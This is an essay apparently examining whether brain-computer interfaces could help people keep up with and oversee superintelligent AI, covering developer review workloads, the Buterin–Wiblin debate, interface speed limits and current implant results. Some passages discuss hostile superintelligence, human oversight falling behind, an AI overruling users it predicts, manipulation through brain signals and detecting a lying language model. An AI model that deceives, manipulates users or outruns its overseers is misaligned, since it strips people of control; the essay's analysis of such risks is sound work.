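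*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to people when agents produce much more. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within 12 months.

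| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company roughly met its target, but AI did not cause the whole increase. Comparing developers before and after they started using AI, and allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that it raised each developer's output by about 46 per cent. Two other methods gave much smaller effects that could be due to chance. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with no limit on spending for AI tools. Even so, the gain was small in its older code. Such differences in conditions and code may help explain why earlier studies disagree. In controlled experiments, programmers finished isolated tasks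 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, but experienced developers working on their own open-source projects in early 2025 were 19 per cent slower with it.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved many more without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly finds that most changes made to open-source software by people working with AI were closed without explicit review.

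This did not obviously lower quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. These are crude measures that would miss many security flaws, but the company may have been right to let AI systems do more of the reviewing.

OpenAI's researchers were still making agents more successful by stepping in, while the software company's reviewers had become the slowest part of the process. The same person can improve the work and slow it down, as when a reviewer catches one serious mistake a week but everything has to wait for the review. A competitor who skips the review will then move faster. The software company responded to the delay mostly by taking people out of the process, and defenders racing against a hostile AI would have a stronger reason to do the same.

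### Deciding what counts as success

In chess, people had less and less to add as engines pulled further ahead of them. Current AI systems are not nearly as far ahead in research, but people will probably also have less to add to any task with a fixed goal once AI systems are that far ahead at it. Defending against a superintelligence would include many such tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or cutting off an intruder.

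The rules of chess define a win, so an engine can improve without anyone telling it what they want. Most human goals are less settled. The software company chose to count merged pull requests, and the count doubled, but He and colleagues could not tell how much the added code was worth. That depends on what the company and its customers want, which a better programming model can't determine without them. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Even in chess, people decide what the game is for. Edwards reports that in 2023, the correspondence chess federation considered a new tiebreak rule to make its tournaments more competitive because wins were so rare.

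Defenders would face many decisions like this. They might have to choose how much surveillance to accept to catch an engineered disease early, or whether to shut down AI systems that hospitals rely on. An AI might learn to predict people's answers so well that they nearly always accepted its advice, as correspondence players accept their engines' moves. The people would then add little skill but still have the authority to refuse.

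People can make many of these choices in advance, so they don't need to match a machine's speed. But the choices have little effect unless somebody can check that the machines are carrying them out, and at the software company, checking was the first task people fell behind on.

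## The proposal to join human brains to computers

The chess players and programmers who fell behind their machines all worked through screens and keyboards. Buterin hopes that a better connection would let people contribute more. He calls brain-computer interfaces a natural first step because they could shorten the communication loop between person and machine "from seconds to milliseconds". They could also reduce the effort of having a computer gather facts, suggest ideas or carry out a plan. He adds that if people gave feedback at every step, they would have less reason to leave the large decisions to the AI.

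In his 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin presented joining human brains to computers as a way for people to avoid becoming pets. He expects some kind of superintelligence to run the world, so he sees a choice between superintelligent AI and superintelligent humans. He would explore about ten routes at once rather than commit to implants.

### From Neuralink to *Phase Lock*

Elon Musk had made a similar argument several years earlier. According to *The era of psychopolitics*, a news release from the Open University of Catalonia, his implant company Neuralink has described itself since its founding in 2016 as medical, humanitarian, transhumanist and politically neutral. Musk's own reasons went beyond medicine. In 2016 he said that even a kind superintelligence would leave people so far behind that they would be like house cats. The next year he said the problem was the slow connection between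 people and computers, since someone typing with their thumbs sends about ten bits a second and a computer can send a trillion. He thought a fast enough interface could create a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence.

Sam Altman used the word "merge" in a 2017 essay of that name. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes his view that people can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or find out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.) Merging, as Altman uses the word, could mean anything from a close friendship with a chatbot to uploading one's brain.

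Altman is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, which announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million in funding, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. OpenAI reportedly made the largest single investment (Dazed's *Braaains*). Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that Altman takes part in a personal capacity, and that AI will infer what users intend from limited and noisy signals. Merge Labs' stated mission, to maximise "human ability, agency, and experience", doesn't mention defending anyone against AI.

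Other companies have similar ambitions. Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reports that Kurzweil, who has long predicted that people will merge with machines, joined the start-up Subsense in September. Subsense wants users to inhale nanoparticles through the nose instead of having surgery.

In October, Saturnin Pugnet (2026) published *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for merging people with AI. He describes a "bandwidth problem" in which AI becomes more capable every year while people still direct it with keyboards, screens and clicks. He sees two ways to keep AI on people's side: constraining it from outside (alignment-by-control) and connecting human values and intentions to it directly (alignment-by-integration). He expects control to hold for the next few years but thinks only integration will last. The "Phase Lock Window" is his name for the time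 people have to set the terms of that integration before AI becomes too powerful to steer. One chapter, "The Case Against the Case", covers objections, and another covers what could go wrong with reading minds on a large scale.

### Three aims

These proposals combine three aims: winning a contest against a hostile AI, keeping a say in a world that AI mostly runs, and making AI safer in the first place. An interface could achieve one and fail at the others.

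A person with an implant can help win a contest against a superintelligence only by improving on an AI working alone, because the attacker would have no human part to slow it down. People who want to keep a say in decisions need machines that carry out what they decide, but they may not need to decide quickly. Brain recordings from a few hundred volunteers could conceivably make AI safer even if nobody else ever had an implant.

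Buterin's claim that people who use tools by hand could not compete is about winning. His fear that people will become pets and Musk's remark about house cats are about keeping a say. Pugnet covers all three aims, but he is most concerned with keeping a say and making AI safer.

### A bird inside a plane

Rob Wiblin told Buterin that merging seemed like a false hope because it would probably come too late. Dangerous AI might exist within five or ten years, he thought, and good interfaces would take longer. Pugnet's timetable has the same problem. If control holds for only a few years, people have only those years to invent, test and deploy interfaces that can convey human values.

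Wiblin's other objection would apply even if the interfaces were ready. He expects that a brain inside a superintelligent system would only slow it down. He asked Buterin to imagine designing something to fly from New York to London as fast as possible. Nobody would build a machine around a bird and leave the bird some of the flying, because a plane is so much more powerful that the bird would only hold it back. An AI could likewise think far faster than a brain and reprogram itself, and the brain did not evolve to work with machines. Companies and countries that adopt AI to keep up with their rivals would then have the same reason to remove the human part. He concluded that merging would work only if someone could ban AI systems that have no human part, which he thought would be very hard.

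Buterin had made almost the same argument a few minutes earlier. If any competition remains, he said, the side that hands all its decisions to machines will win. He used this to argue that people who merely give orders to AI would end up as pets. But the argument applies equally to people with implants, unless their brains supply something the machine lacks.

Some supporters of merging count on competition to spread brain chips. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the audience at TED 2026 that a colleague would get a chip first and that they would eventually give in, as they had with smartphones, according to an article that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reposted. He may be right, but competition would continue after everyone had a chip, and it would then favour whoever relied least on their own brain.

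Buterin replied to Wiblin that intelligence, unlike flight, isn't easy to specify. An engineer can improve a plane without knowing anything about society, but success among people often depends on political games. He cited Robin Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved mainly because people needed to deceive one another and detect deception, and concluded that people are already well adapted to complicated social situations. He added that AI development is already like building a plane around a bird, because developers train AI on terabytes of text and video that people made.

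The point about training is true, but it gives little support to merging. Human writing helps to make an AI system, but the people who wrote it don't have to be connected when the system runs. In the same way, the Wright brothers worked out how to steer partly by watching birds twist their wingtips, but their plane didn't need birds to fly. Human writing contains a great deal about persuasion, bargaining and deceit, so AI systems can learn social skills from it. Evolution gave people a head start in politics that may last for a while, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stay ahead.

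Buterin argues more convincingly that people may still be needed to decide what counts as success, as they are with chess engines. But an AI could simply ask them. Buterin conceded that his reply might hold only in the short term, and that strong enough competition might eventually select against consciousness.

Wiblin's analogy also leaves out the passengers. They make a plane heavier and slower, but airlines carry them anyway because that is what the plane is for. Someone who wants human beings to keep running their own affairs could accept a slower system for the same reason. This works only as long as nobody is trying to destroy that system with a faster one that has no humans in it.

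### How much time an interface would save

Amdahl's law limits a human-computer team too, with human thinking taking the place of slow physical work. If a share *h* of the original time stays human and the machine does the rest *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

The table assumes a machine 1,000 times as fast as a person and a job that would take the person 100 hours.

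| Share that stays human | Speed-up | Time for the job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50 hours |
| 10% | 10 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 91 | 66 minutes |
| 0.1% | 500 | 12 minutes |
| none | 1,000 | 6 minutes |

If the person does 1 per cent of the work, the team takes 66 minutes, and the machine is idle for 60 of them. A fully automated attacker could do the job 11 times in those 66 minutes.

A faster connection hardly changes this. Suppose someone takes 30 seconds to make a decision, 25 of them thinking and five typing and reading. Musk and Pugnet worry about bandwidth, which accounts for only the five seconds. A perfect interface would remove those and make the decision 1.2 times as fast. An organisation could process as many decisions by hiring a sixth person for every five it employs.

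An interface helps much more when communication takes up most of the time. Someone who can't speak or move might reach a decision in five seconds and need 55 more to spell it out. A perfect interface would make that person twelve times faster. So the medical case for these devices can be excellent even if they contribute little to a contest with an AI.

The team can also get faster by giving the machine more of the work and the person less. Otherwise the person has to think faster. If the person did 10 per cent of the work, they would have to think about 90 times faster than today for the team to reach half the machine's speed. Pugnet expects interfaces to eventually increase the bandwidth of the mind itself, which would shorten the other 25 seconds. That is a much larger claim than saying they will speed up the connection, and uploading is the only step Buterin proposes that has an obvious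 way to achieve anything like it.

The formula assumes that the machine waits while the person thinks. In practice, it could work on something else or follow rules that people had agreed in advance. A thousand people could also each consider a different question at the same time. These measures would reduce the delay from involving people without requiring an implant.

### Keeping a say

Wiblin wasn't convinced that losing control to friendly machines would be so bad. He had enjoyed his childhood, when his parents kept him safe and let him play, though he didn't understand what they were doing. Buterin answered that many people clearly feel otherwise, such as those who keep working after making more than ten million dollars. Wiblin suspected that such people are overrepresented in the news and that many others are happy with a quiet family life. They agreed that the proposal might still go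 ahead even if only a minority wanted it, because that minority would pursue it.

People don't need much bandwidth to exercise authority. Voters regularly remove governments, though each voter conveys only a few bits every few years. But people do need to understand what they are deciding. In Buterin's example, an adult talks an eight-year-old owner into signing a release. The child doesn't understand the decision, and a faster way of giving orders wouldn't help. An interface might help if it let people follow an AI's reasoning more closely, but they would still depend on the AI to show them its real reasoning.

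An interface could also reduce a person's control if the AI has to infer what the person means. Suppose the AI predicts that a user will choose option A 95 per cent of the time, and the brain signal is right 80 per cent of the time. If the user chooses B and the signal correctly indicates B, an AI that combines the prediction with the signal will still calculate an 83 per cent probability that the user wants A. The more predictable people are, the more often such a system would overrule them when they do something unexpected. It could ask them to confirm, but that would take some of the time the interface was meant to save.

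An interface that reads brain signals can be too fast for some decisions. According to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead*, Buterin argued in August 2025 that more human input can make AI's results better and safer, and he hoped for an interface that reacts to its user while the AI is producing something. This could work very well for editing a picture. But a person deciding whether to shut down a hospital's AI systems needs time for second thoughts, and a signal measured within milliseconds would capture a first reaction.

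### Making AI safer

Buterin thinks joining human brains to computers could make AI safer because people would correct the AI at each step, before it carried out a bad plan. This is attractive when there are few enough steps for people to follow. At 30 seconds a decision, one person can approve 960 actions in an eight-hour day, and a perfect interface would raise that to 1,152. If an AI takes 100,000 actions a day, the interface would raise the share that person can approve from 0.96 to 1.15 per cent.

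Pugnet suggests two other routes to safer AI. Developers could use the brain as a blueprint for AI that shares human values, and they could train AI on brain signals, so that it learns what people want directly instead of from the text and pictures they leave behind. But plenty of people with ordinary brains have done terrible things, so the blueprint would need improving. A brain also contains conflicting wishes. A smoker who is trying to quit may have both a strong craving and a firm intention to resist it, and a developer couldn't tell from the brain signals which of these the AI should serve.

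A more modest proposal would use the brain to check ideas about AI. *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* gives the example of a language model that answers a question falsely even though it answers correctly in other contexts. The model may be lying, or it may be playing a character who gives wrong answers. Researchers with a theory of what lying looks like inside a mind could test it on human brains first. They could ask volunteers to lie in some trials and act a part in others, see whether they could use the theory to tell the two apart, and then apply it to the model. This would work only if brains and language models lie in similar ways, which nobody has shown. But it doesn't require anyone to think as fast as an AI, and it could begin with a small group of volunteers.

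Buterin also hopes for a political benefit. If brain-computer interfaces attracted billions of dollars from investors and governments, their makers would have a reason to argue that AI separate from people is the dangerous kind. AI companies have no such reason today. The interface industry could then support a ban on such AI, a difficult measure that Wiblin thought merging would require. But it would also have a reason to exaggerate what its devices could do.

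### A way in for attackers

Connecting defenders' brains to computers could expose them to attack. *Neuro-Cyberattack* (Guerin, 2026), a French defence article, warns that linking a soldier's brain to a machine also links it to cyberspace. A hostile superintelligence would have an obvious reason to target the people able to shut it down. If they all used the same model of implant, one flaw could expose all of them.

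The software in current brain-computer interfaces gives little reason to trust their security. *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes an "enormous and unguarded attack surface" and mentions over 300 vulnerabilities that Madhavapeddy and his colleagues found in 2022 work on wearable headsets. That count is weak evidence about the security of implants, but it does suggest that makers of brain devices have not treated attackers as a priority.

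An attacker's options depend on whether the device only reads brain signals or also writes them. Kozai (2026), in *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, compares electrical stimulation of the brain to putting a charge on all the wires in an office building. Everyone would notice a garbled message, but nobody would know what it meant or whom it was for. Inserting a particular thought is therefore currently impossible. However, the two-way exchange that Buterin wants would need devices that send the brain precise, meaningful signals, and building them would remove this protection.

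Attackers can do harm without writing anything, by stealing recordings, switching a device off at a critical moment or changing the decision it passes on. Sergi Parellada, lead author of the study that UOC describes, argues that companies already use data about people's behaviour to steer them, and that Neuralink could extend this to unconscious processes. The second claim is a prediction, since the device is still experimental. The interface that Buterin hopes for could create the same danger. An AI that registers a user's reaction to every sentence can use those reactions to write what the user wants, or to find out which sentences are most persuasive. That would make the manipulation problem that Wei Dai describes worse, because the manipulator would no longer have to wait and count how many people changed their minds.

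Buterin acknowledges the danger of machines that read and write people's minds. He wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the field, rather than closed companies and venture capital funds. With open code, outsiders could look for flaws and check what a device does with its data. That is an advantage, but finding flaws doesn't get them fixed. In 2026, open-source projects had a long queue of reported flaws that hadn't been patched. Users would also need a way to verify that the device in their head runs the published code, and repairing a hardware flaw might require another operation.

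His two hopes for the field also conflict. A volunteer movement could be trustworthy but would struggle to pay for years of clinical trials. An industry rich enough to lobby against AI companies would probably consist of the closed, investor-funded companies he distrusts. Merge Labs, which has $252 million and OpenAI as an investor, is much closer to the second kind.

Engineers could avoid some of the risk by building devices that read the brain but cannot write to it. The user would see the machine's answers on an ordinary screen. If typing took three of the five seconds in the earlier example and reading took two, the device would save only the typing time, making a 30-second decision 1.11 times as fast instead of 1.2 times. That is a small loss of speed for preventing the machine from writing directly to the brain, the most alarming way it could influence the user, although the screen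 could still show the user something false.

### Who would get one

Torres expects the rich to reserve merging for themselves, and asks who would own the computers involved. Seth (2024) also raises inequality, along with privacy and autonomy, in the essay *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*. Buterin answers that the divide between enhanced and unenhanced people already exists, because some people can use ChatGPT and others can't. But a chatbot account costs far less than brain surgery, and people can cancel it. Buterin also thinks superintelligent AI acting independently of people would make all these problems worse, and he may be right.

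Unequal access to implants matters most when the goal is for people to keep a say in governing AI. If only 10,000 people had implants that let them take part, the other eight billion would depend on their goodwill. Defending against a hostile AI might take only a few enhanced people, if enhancement worked. Research on safer AI also needs few volunteers, but their values might not represent anyone else's.

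An operation spreads slowly even when it has goodwill and money behind it. By 2022, about four decades after the first commercial models, surgeons had fitted roughly a million cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve. That is about one for every 8,000 people alive. A method like Subsense's could spread much faster if it worked.

People with implants can also lose them. Entrevue's *Implants cérébraux en essais* describes Rita Leggett, an Australian who received an implant for her epilepsy. The company that made it went bankrupt two years later, and she had the implant removed against her will. If the software were open source, others could maintain it after a company failed, but somebody would still have to supply parts and medical care.

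In November 2026, current and former participants in implant trials published recommendations in the BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026). It covers 13 areas, including consent, the privacy of brain data and care after a trial. According to Entrevue, they want participants to have free access to their own data at all times and researchers to commit to keeping devices working. These demands apply to medical trials with few participants, but if people needed implants to keep a say over AI, somebody would have to make the same commitments to everyone with an implant, probably for life.

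## What brain-computer interfaces can do so far

Researchers have tested brain-computer interfaces mainly on people who are paralysed or can't speak. For them, an implant bypasses a damaged nerve or muscle. A healthy person trying to keep up with an AI would need a channel that works better than their own voice and hands, which is much harder.

### From a brain signal to a word

When someone tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex send out brief electrical pulses called spikes. They do so even if a broken spinal cord stops the command from reaching the hand. An implant makes use of this in four steps:

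1. Electrodes close to the neurons pick up the pulses, which are well under a thousandth of a volt.
2. A chip amplifies the signal, turns it into numbers and counts the spikes on each electrode many times a second.
3. A program called a decoder estimates from these counts what the person is trying to do.
4. A computer moves a cursor or displays a word accordingly, and the person sees the result and adjusts.

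The simplest decoder for a cursor gives each electrode a weight. If *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the spike rates on *n* electrodes, the cursor's horizontal speed is

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

A second set of weights gives the vertical speed. To find the weights, researchers ask the user to imagine following a cursor that the computer moves. They then know the intended movement at each moment and choose the weights that best reproduce it. The signals drift over time, so many systems need regular recalibration.

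Speech takes a more elaborate decoder. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes one tested with a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. While she tried to say a sentence, a neural network estimated every 80 milliseconds which speech sound she was attempting, and a language model searched for the most likely words. If the network gave *b* and *p* similar probabilities, the language model would rank "take a bath" above "take a path". The language model corrects many errors but can also replace an unusual word with a common one.

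The recordings contain far more data than the words decoded from them. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate of only a few characters. Angle runs Paradromics, which makes implants with high data rates, so he has a commercial interest in the point, but it is sound.

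### Where the electrodes go

Electrodes inside the cortex give the clearest signals because they can pick up single neurons. The usual device is a small square with up to 100 stiff needles, each about a millimetre long. Neuralink's robot instead inserts flexible threads that carry 1,024 electrodes in total. Both kinds damage some tissue, and scarring can weaken the signal.

Some electrodes rest on the surface of the cortex without piercing it, though surgeons still have to open the skull to place them. Each one picks up the combined activity of many thousands of neurons. In December 2025, engineers at Columbia University and their partners published a surface chip called BISC. It is thinner than a human hair and can record from 1,024 of its 65,536 electrodes at a time. They had tested it in pigs and monkeys, so there is no human typing or speaking speed to compare with those of the other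 devices.

Synchron's implant doesn't require opening the skull. A doctor pushes the implant, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, up through the jugular vein until it lies in a large vein next to the motor cortex. The signals weaken as they cross the vein wall. In 2021 Thomas Oxley and colleagues reported that two men with ALS had used an eye tracker to move a cursor and the implant to click.

Methods that need no surgery give much poorer signals because the skull blurs them. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a headband managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, against 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse. In 2025 a team at Meta used recordings made outside the head to decode what 35 volunteers were typing. The team got 32 per cent of characters wrong with a magnetic scanner, which fills a shielded room, and 67 per cent wrong with a wearable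 electrode cap.

### The best results

Before 2023, the record for communicating through a brain implant was 90 characters, or about 18 words, a minute, set by a paralysed man who imagined writing by hand. In 2023, Willett and colleagues more than tripled that speed, but their system got almost one word in four wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Sean Metzger and colleagues reached a higher speed that year with electrodes on the surface of the brain, but their system also made frequent errors.

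Accuracy then improved sharply. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man with ALS whose system reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary on its first day, after half an hour of training. On the second day it reached 90.2 per cent with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and with more training it sustained 97.5 per cent for over eight months. In a 2025 preprint, the same team reported that he had since used it at home for thousands of hours, at nearly twice his earlier speed.

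The best typing result comes from a system whose users try to press keys with their paralysed fingers. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the system needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration and that both participants used it at home. The faster participant could still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and would probably have been quicker dictating.

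All of these users tried to move muscles, which can be tiring. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues tested inner speech with four participants, who only imagined the words. The system also picked up some words that participants had not meant to share, such as numbers they were counting in their heads. To prevent this, the team added a password. One participant unlocked the decoder by imagining the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98 per cent of the time.

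Neuralink publishes its results mostly in blog posts. *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), a summary of them on the enthusiast site Tesla Mag, reports that participants typed by imagining ten finger movements, each linked to a letter. Paradromics ran its own benchmark on sheep. In the table, "claim" marks company figures that no journal had reviewed.

| Date | Result | Participants | Electrodes | Task | Speed | Errors |
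|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Oxley and colleagues (Synchron) | 2 | 16, in a vein | clicking on letters with an eye tracker | 14 and 20 characters a minute | about 7% of clicks |
| 2023 | Willett and colleagues | 1 | 256, in the cortex | attempted speech | 62 words a minute | 23.8% of words |
| 2023 | Metzger and colleagues | 1 | 253, on the surface | attempted speech | 78 words a minute | 25% of words |
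| 2024 | Card and colleagues | 1 | 256, in the cortex | attempted speech | 32 words a minute | 2.5% of words |
| 2025 | Card and colleagues, preprint | the same man | 256, in the cortex | attempted speech at home | 56 words a minute | about 1% of words, in separate tests |
| 2025 | Kunz and colleagues | 4 | in the cortex | imagined speech | no comparable figure | 26% of words at best |
| 2026 | Brown University | 2 | in the cortex | attempted finger typing | 22 words a minute (the faster user) | 1.6% of words |
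| 2026 | Neuralink, claim | several | 1,024, in the cortex | imagined finger typing | up to 40 words a minute | not given |
| 2026 | Neuralink, claim | several | 1,024, in the cortex | clicking on squares | 8 to over 10 bits per second | included in the speed |
| 2025 | Paradromics, claim | sheep | 421, in the cortex | identifying sounds the sheep heard | over 200 bits per second | included in the speed |

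Most of these results come from one or two people, whom researchers chose partly because they seemed likely to do well. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review that covers the first three speech systems, also notes that such devices send nothing back into the brain.

### What the bits measure

Paradromics says its implant conveyed more than 200 bits per second in sheep, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The company played sequences of tones to the sheep and measured how well it could identify the tones from recordings of the part of the brain that handles hearing. This is a reasonable test of the hardware, but the sheep were not trying to communicate, and a person using the implant might reach only a small fraction of that rate.

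Neuralink's figure comes from a game in which the user clicks on one highlighted square in a grid. With 900 squares, each correct click conveys log₂ 900, or 9.8 bits, so one correct click a second gives 9.8 bits per second. Neuralink says that a healthy person using a mouse scores 8 to 10 bits per second in this game. People using a mouse in the headband study scored only about two thirds as much, because the researchers used a different task and formula. Bit rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

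For text, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use a simple conversion. They count five characters to a word and one bit to a character. One bit sounds low, since choosing among 26 letters at random would take 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. A speed of *v* words a minute is then

*v* × 5 × 1 / 60 = *v*/12 bits per second

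The last column of the next table counts only the correct words. This still slightly overstates how much is communicated, because a listener doesn't know which words are wrong.

| | Words a minute | Bits per second | Correct words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 160 | 13.3 | |
| Very fast typing | 120 | 10 | |
| Metzger and colleagues | 78 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Willett and colleagues | 62 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
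| Card and colleagues, at home | 56 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Average typing | 51 | 4.3 | |
| Neuralink's finger typing, claim | 40 | 3.3 | unknown |
| Brown University | 22 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The best speech implants now match an average typist and convey about a third as much as a clear speaker. The typing average comes from a study of 168,000 volunteers cited by The New York Times (2024). Neuralink's speech trial aims for 140 words a minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). That would greatly help someone who can't speak, but healthy people can already speak that fast.

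Assuming one bit per character affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between speech implants and natural speech. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured by its sounds and about 13 when measured by its words. Measuring by sounds would also triple a speech implant's rate, so natural speech would still be faster.

### The limit on human output

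Psychologists have tried to measure the speed of human choices in bits since the 1950s. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts, William Hick found in 1952 that people's reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of options. Each doubling of the number of options adds one bit of information and roughly the same delay, so the rate stays constant.

Zheng and Meister collected such measurements for many activities and found that most, including typing at 120 words a minute and playing the video game *StarCraft* professionally, are near 10 bits per second. The measurements range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

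Slow fingers could explain typing speeds, but not how slowly people take in information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible positions, so studying it means taking in about 65 bits. A leading player did this in 5.5 seconds, at 11.8 bits per second, and then needed about 7.5 seconds to make the turns. If the hands were the main obstacle, the player should have studied the cube much faster than they turned it. Memory champions don't take in information much faster either, even though they can take their time recalling it.

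Zheng and Meister conclude that the limit lies mostly in thought, which handles one task at a time. They use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich stream of thoughts that a faster connection could transmit. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which is slow enough that he could use a telephone instead.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski have objected that this leaves out the unconscious control of movement. Walking and recovering from a stumble take a great deal of information that nobody consciously chooses. In a rough calculation, Angle finds that describing a person's posture ten times a second takes 465 bits per second if each of 14 groups of joints can take ten positions. But Sauerbrei told the New York Times that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.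 Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, make the same distinction and use the 10 bits only for language, reading and deliberate choice. So an implant might one day help someone control a complicated robot body with the skill of an athlete, without helping them decide any faster what the robot should do.

Measuring behaviour may also miss thinking that never becomes behaviour. A chess player who considers many positions for ten minutes and then chooses one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.008 bits per second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist, and calls its size an open empirical question. But a faster connection would hardly help the chess player, because the player has only one move to report.

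A decoder could also use signals that people don't send deliberately. Jiang mentions signs of attention, fatigue and the sense of having made an error. An AI that noticed its user's surprise could stop and ask what was wrong, and the signal might convey more than the user could say in the same time. However, a reaction isn't a decision, and Jiang argues that a signal counts as a person's own expression only once they have selected and confirmed it, which takes time. The imagined password in Kunz's study is a simple form of such confirmation.

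If Zheng and Meister are roughly right, a faster output channel would not help healthy people much. Someone who types at the average speed could already communicate about three times as fast by speaking into a microphone at 160 words a minute, without surgery. An implant would have to be faster than that to be useful. Reading speed gives some idea of how much faster it could be, since reading involves no speaking or typing. People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so someone who could compose sentences as fast as they read them would be about 1.5 times as fast as a speaker, though most people probably can't. Even a fivefold gain would be small compared with a machine that thinks a thousand times faster.

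Neuralink's results are consistent with a limit of this kind. Its first participant reached 9.51 bits per second with only about 150 of his electrodes, or 15 per cent, active, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Later participants with many more working electrodes have reached just over 10, according to the company's published figures. The clicking game may be limiting their scores, since healthy people using a mouse score about the same. A better test would be whether implants with 10,000 electrodes let people write a report, or correct an AI's plan, faster than they can by talking.

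### Sending signals into the brain

A person working closely with an AI would also have to take in what it produces. Implants can already send some signals into the brain by stimulating neurons with small currents, and touch is one of the more successful cases. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues stimulated the part of a paralysed man's brain that receives touch from the hand whenever the robotic arm he was controlling touched something. He could feel when the hand had made contact and how firmly it was gripping, and his typical time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. Since then, other participants have felt edges and movement across the skin when researchers sent current through several electrodes in a pattern.

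Interfaces that produce vision are cruder. Stimulating one point in the visual cortex makes a person see a small flash of light. In 2020 Michael Beauchamp and colleagues stimulated neighbouring points in sequence, as if tracing a letter on the palm of a hand, and blind participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. This conveyed less than 6.7 bits per second, which would be the rate for 26 equally likely letters, because the participants had fewer shapes to choose from.

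Retinal implants have recently done better than Zheng and Meister suggested in 2024, when they called the approach unsuccessful. In a trial published in October 2025, 38 people who had lost their central vision had a chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels implanted under the retina. Of the 32 tested a year later, 26 could read noticeably smaller letters than before. The implant still gives far poorer sight than a healthy eye.

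None of this would be an improvement for a sighted person. The optic nerve can already carry about 100 million bits per second, of which people consciously use a few dozen at most, and a screen can show more than anyone can read. To improve on a screen, an implant would have to put knowledge into the brain without the person reading or listening, and nobody knows how to do that. Knowledge of a fact probably depends on connections among many neurons, arranged differently in each brain, and current stimulators reach only a few hundred points.

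Jiang doubts that anyone could upload a skill to a brain. Playing the piano depends on the player's own hands, muscles and hearing, so a pattern of brain activity copied from one pianist would not fit another person. Stimulation might still speed up practice by giving better feedback. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain, which is what a partnership with an AI would mostly need.

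### Healthy people

No published trial has shown a healthy person thinking better or faster with an implant. Researchers haven't really tried, because it is hard to justify brain surgery on someone who doesn't need it.

The nearest evidence for augmentation comes from people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues asked 25 of them to memorise lists of words. The researchers stimulated the brain only when its activity suggested that the person was about to forget a word, and recall improved by about 15 per cent. In a smaller study the same year, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported gains of about 35 per cent in remembering pictures. Epilepsy often impairs memory, however, so the stimulation may have been correcting a fault. Remembering a few more words from a list is also very different from reasoning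 faster, and people can already keep track of words by writing them down.

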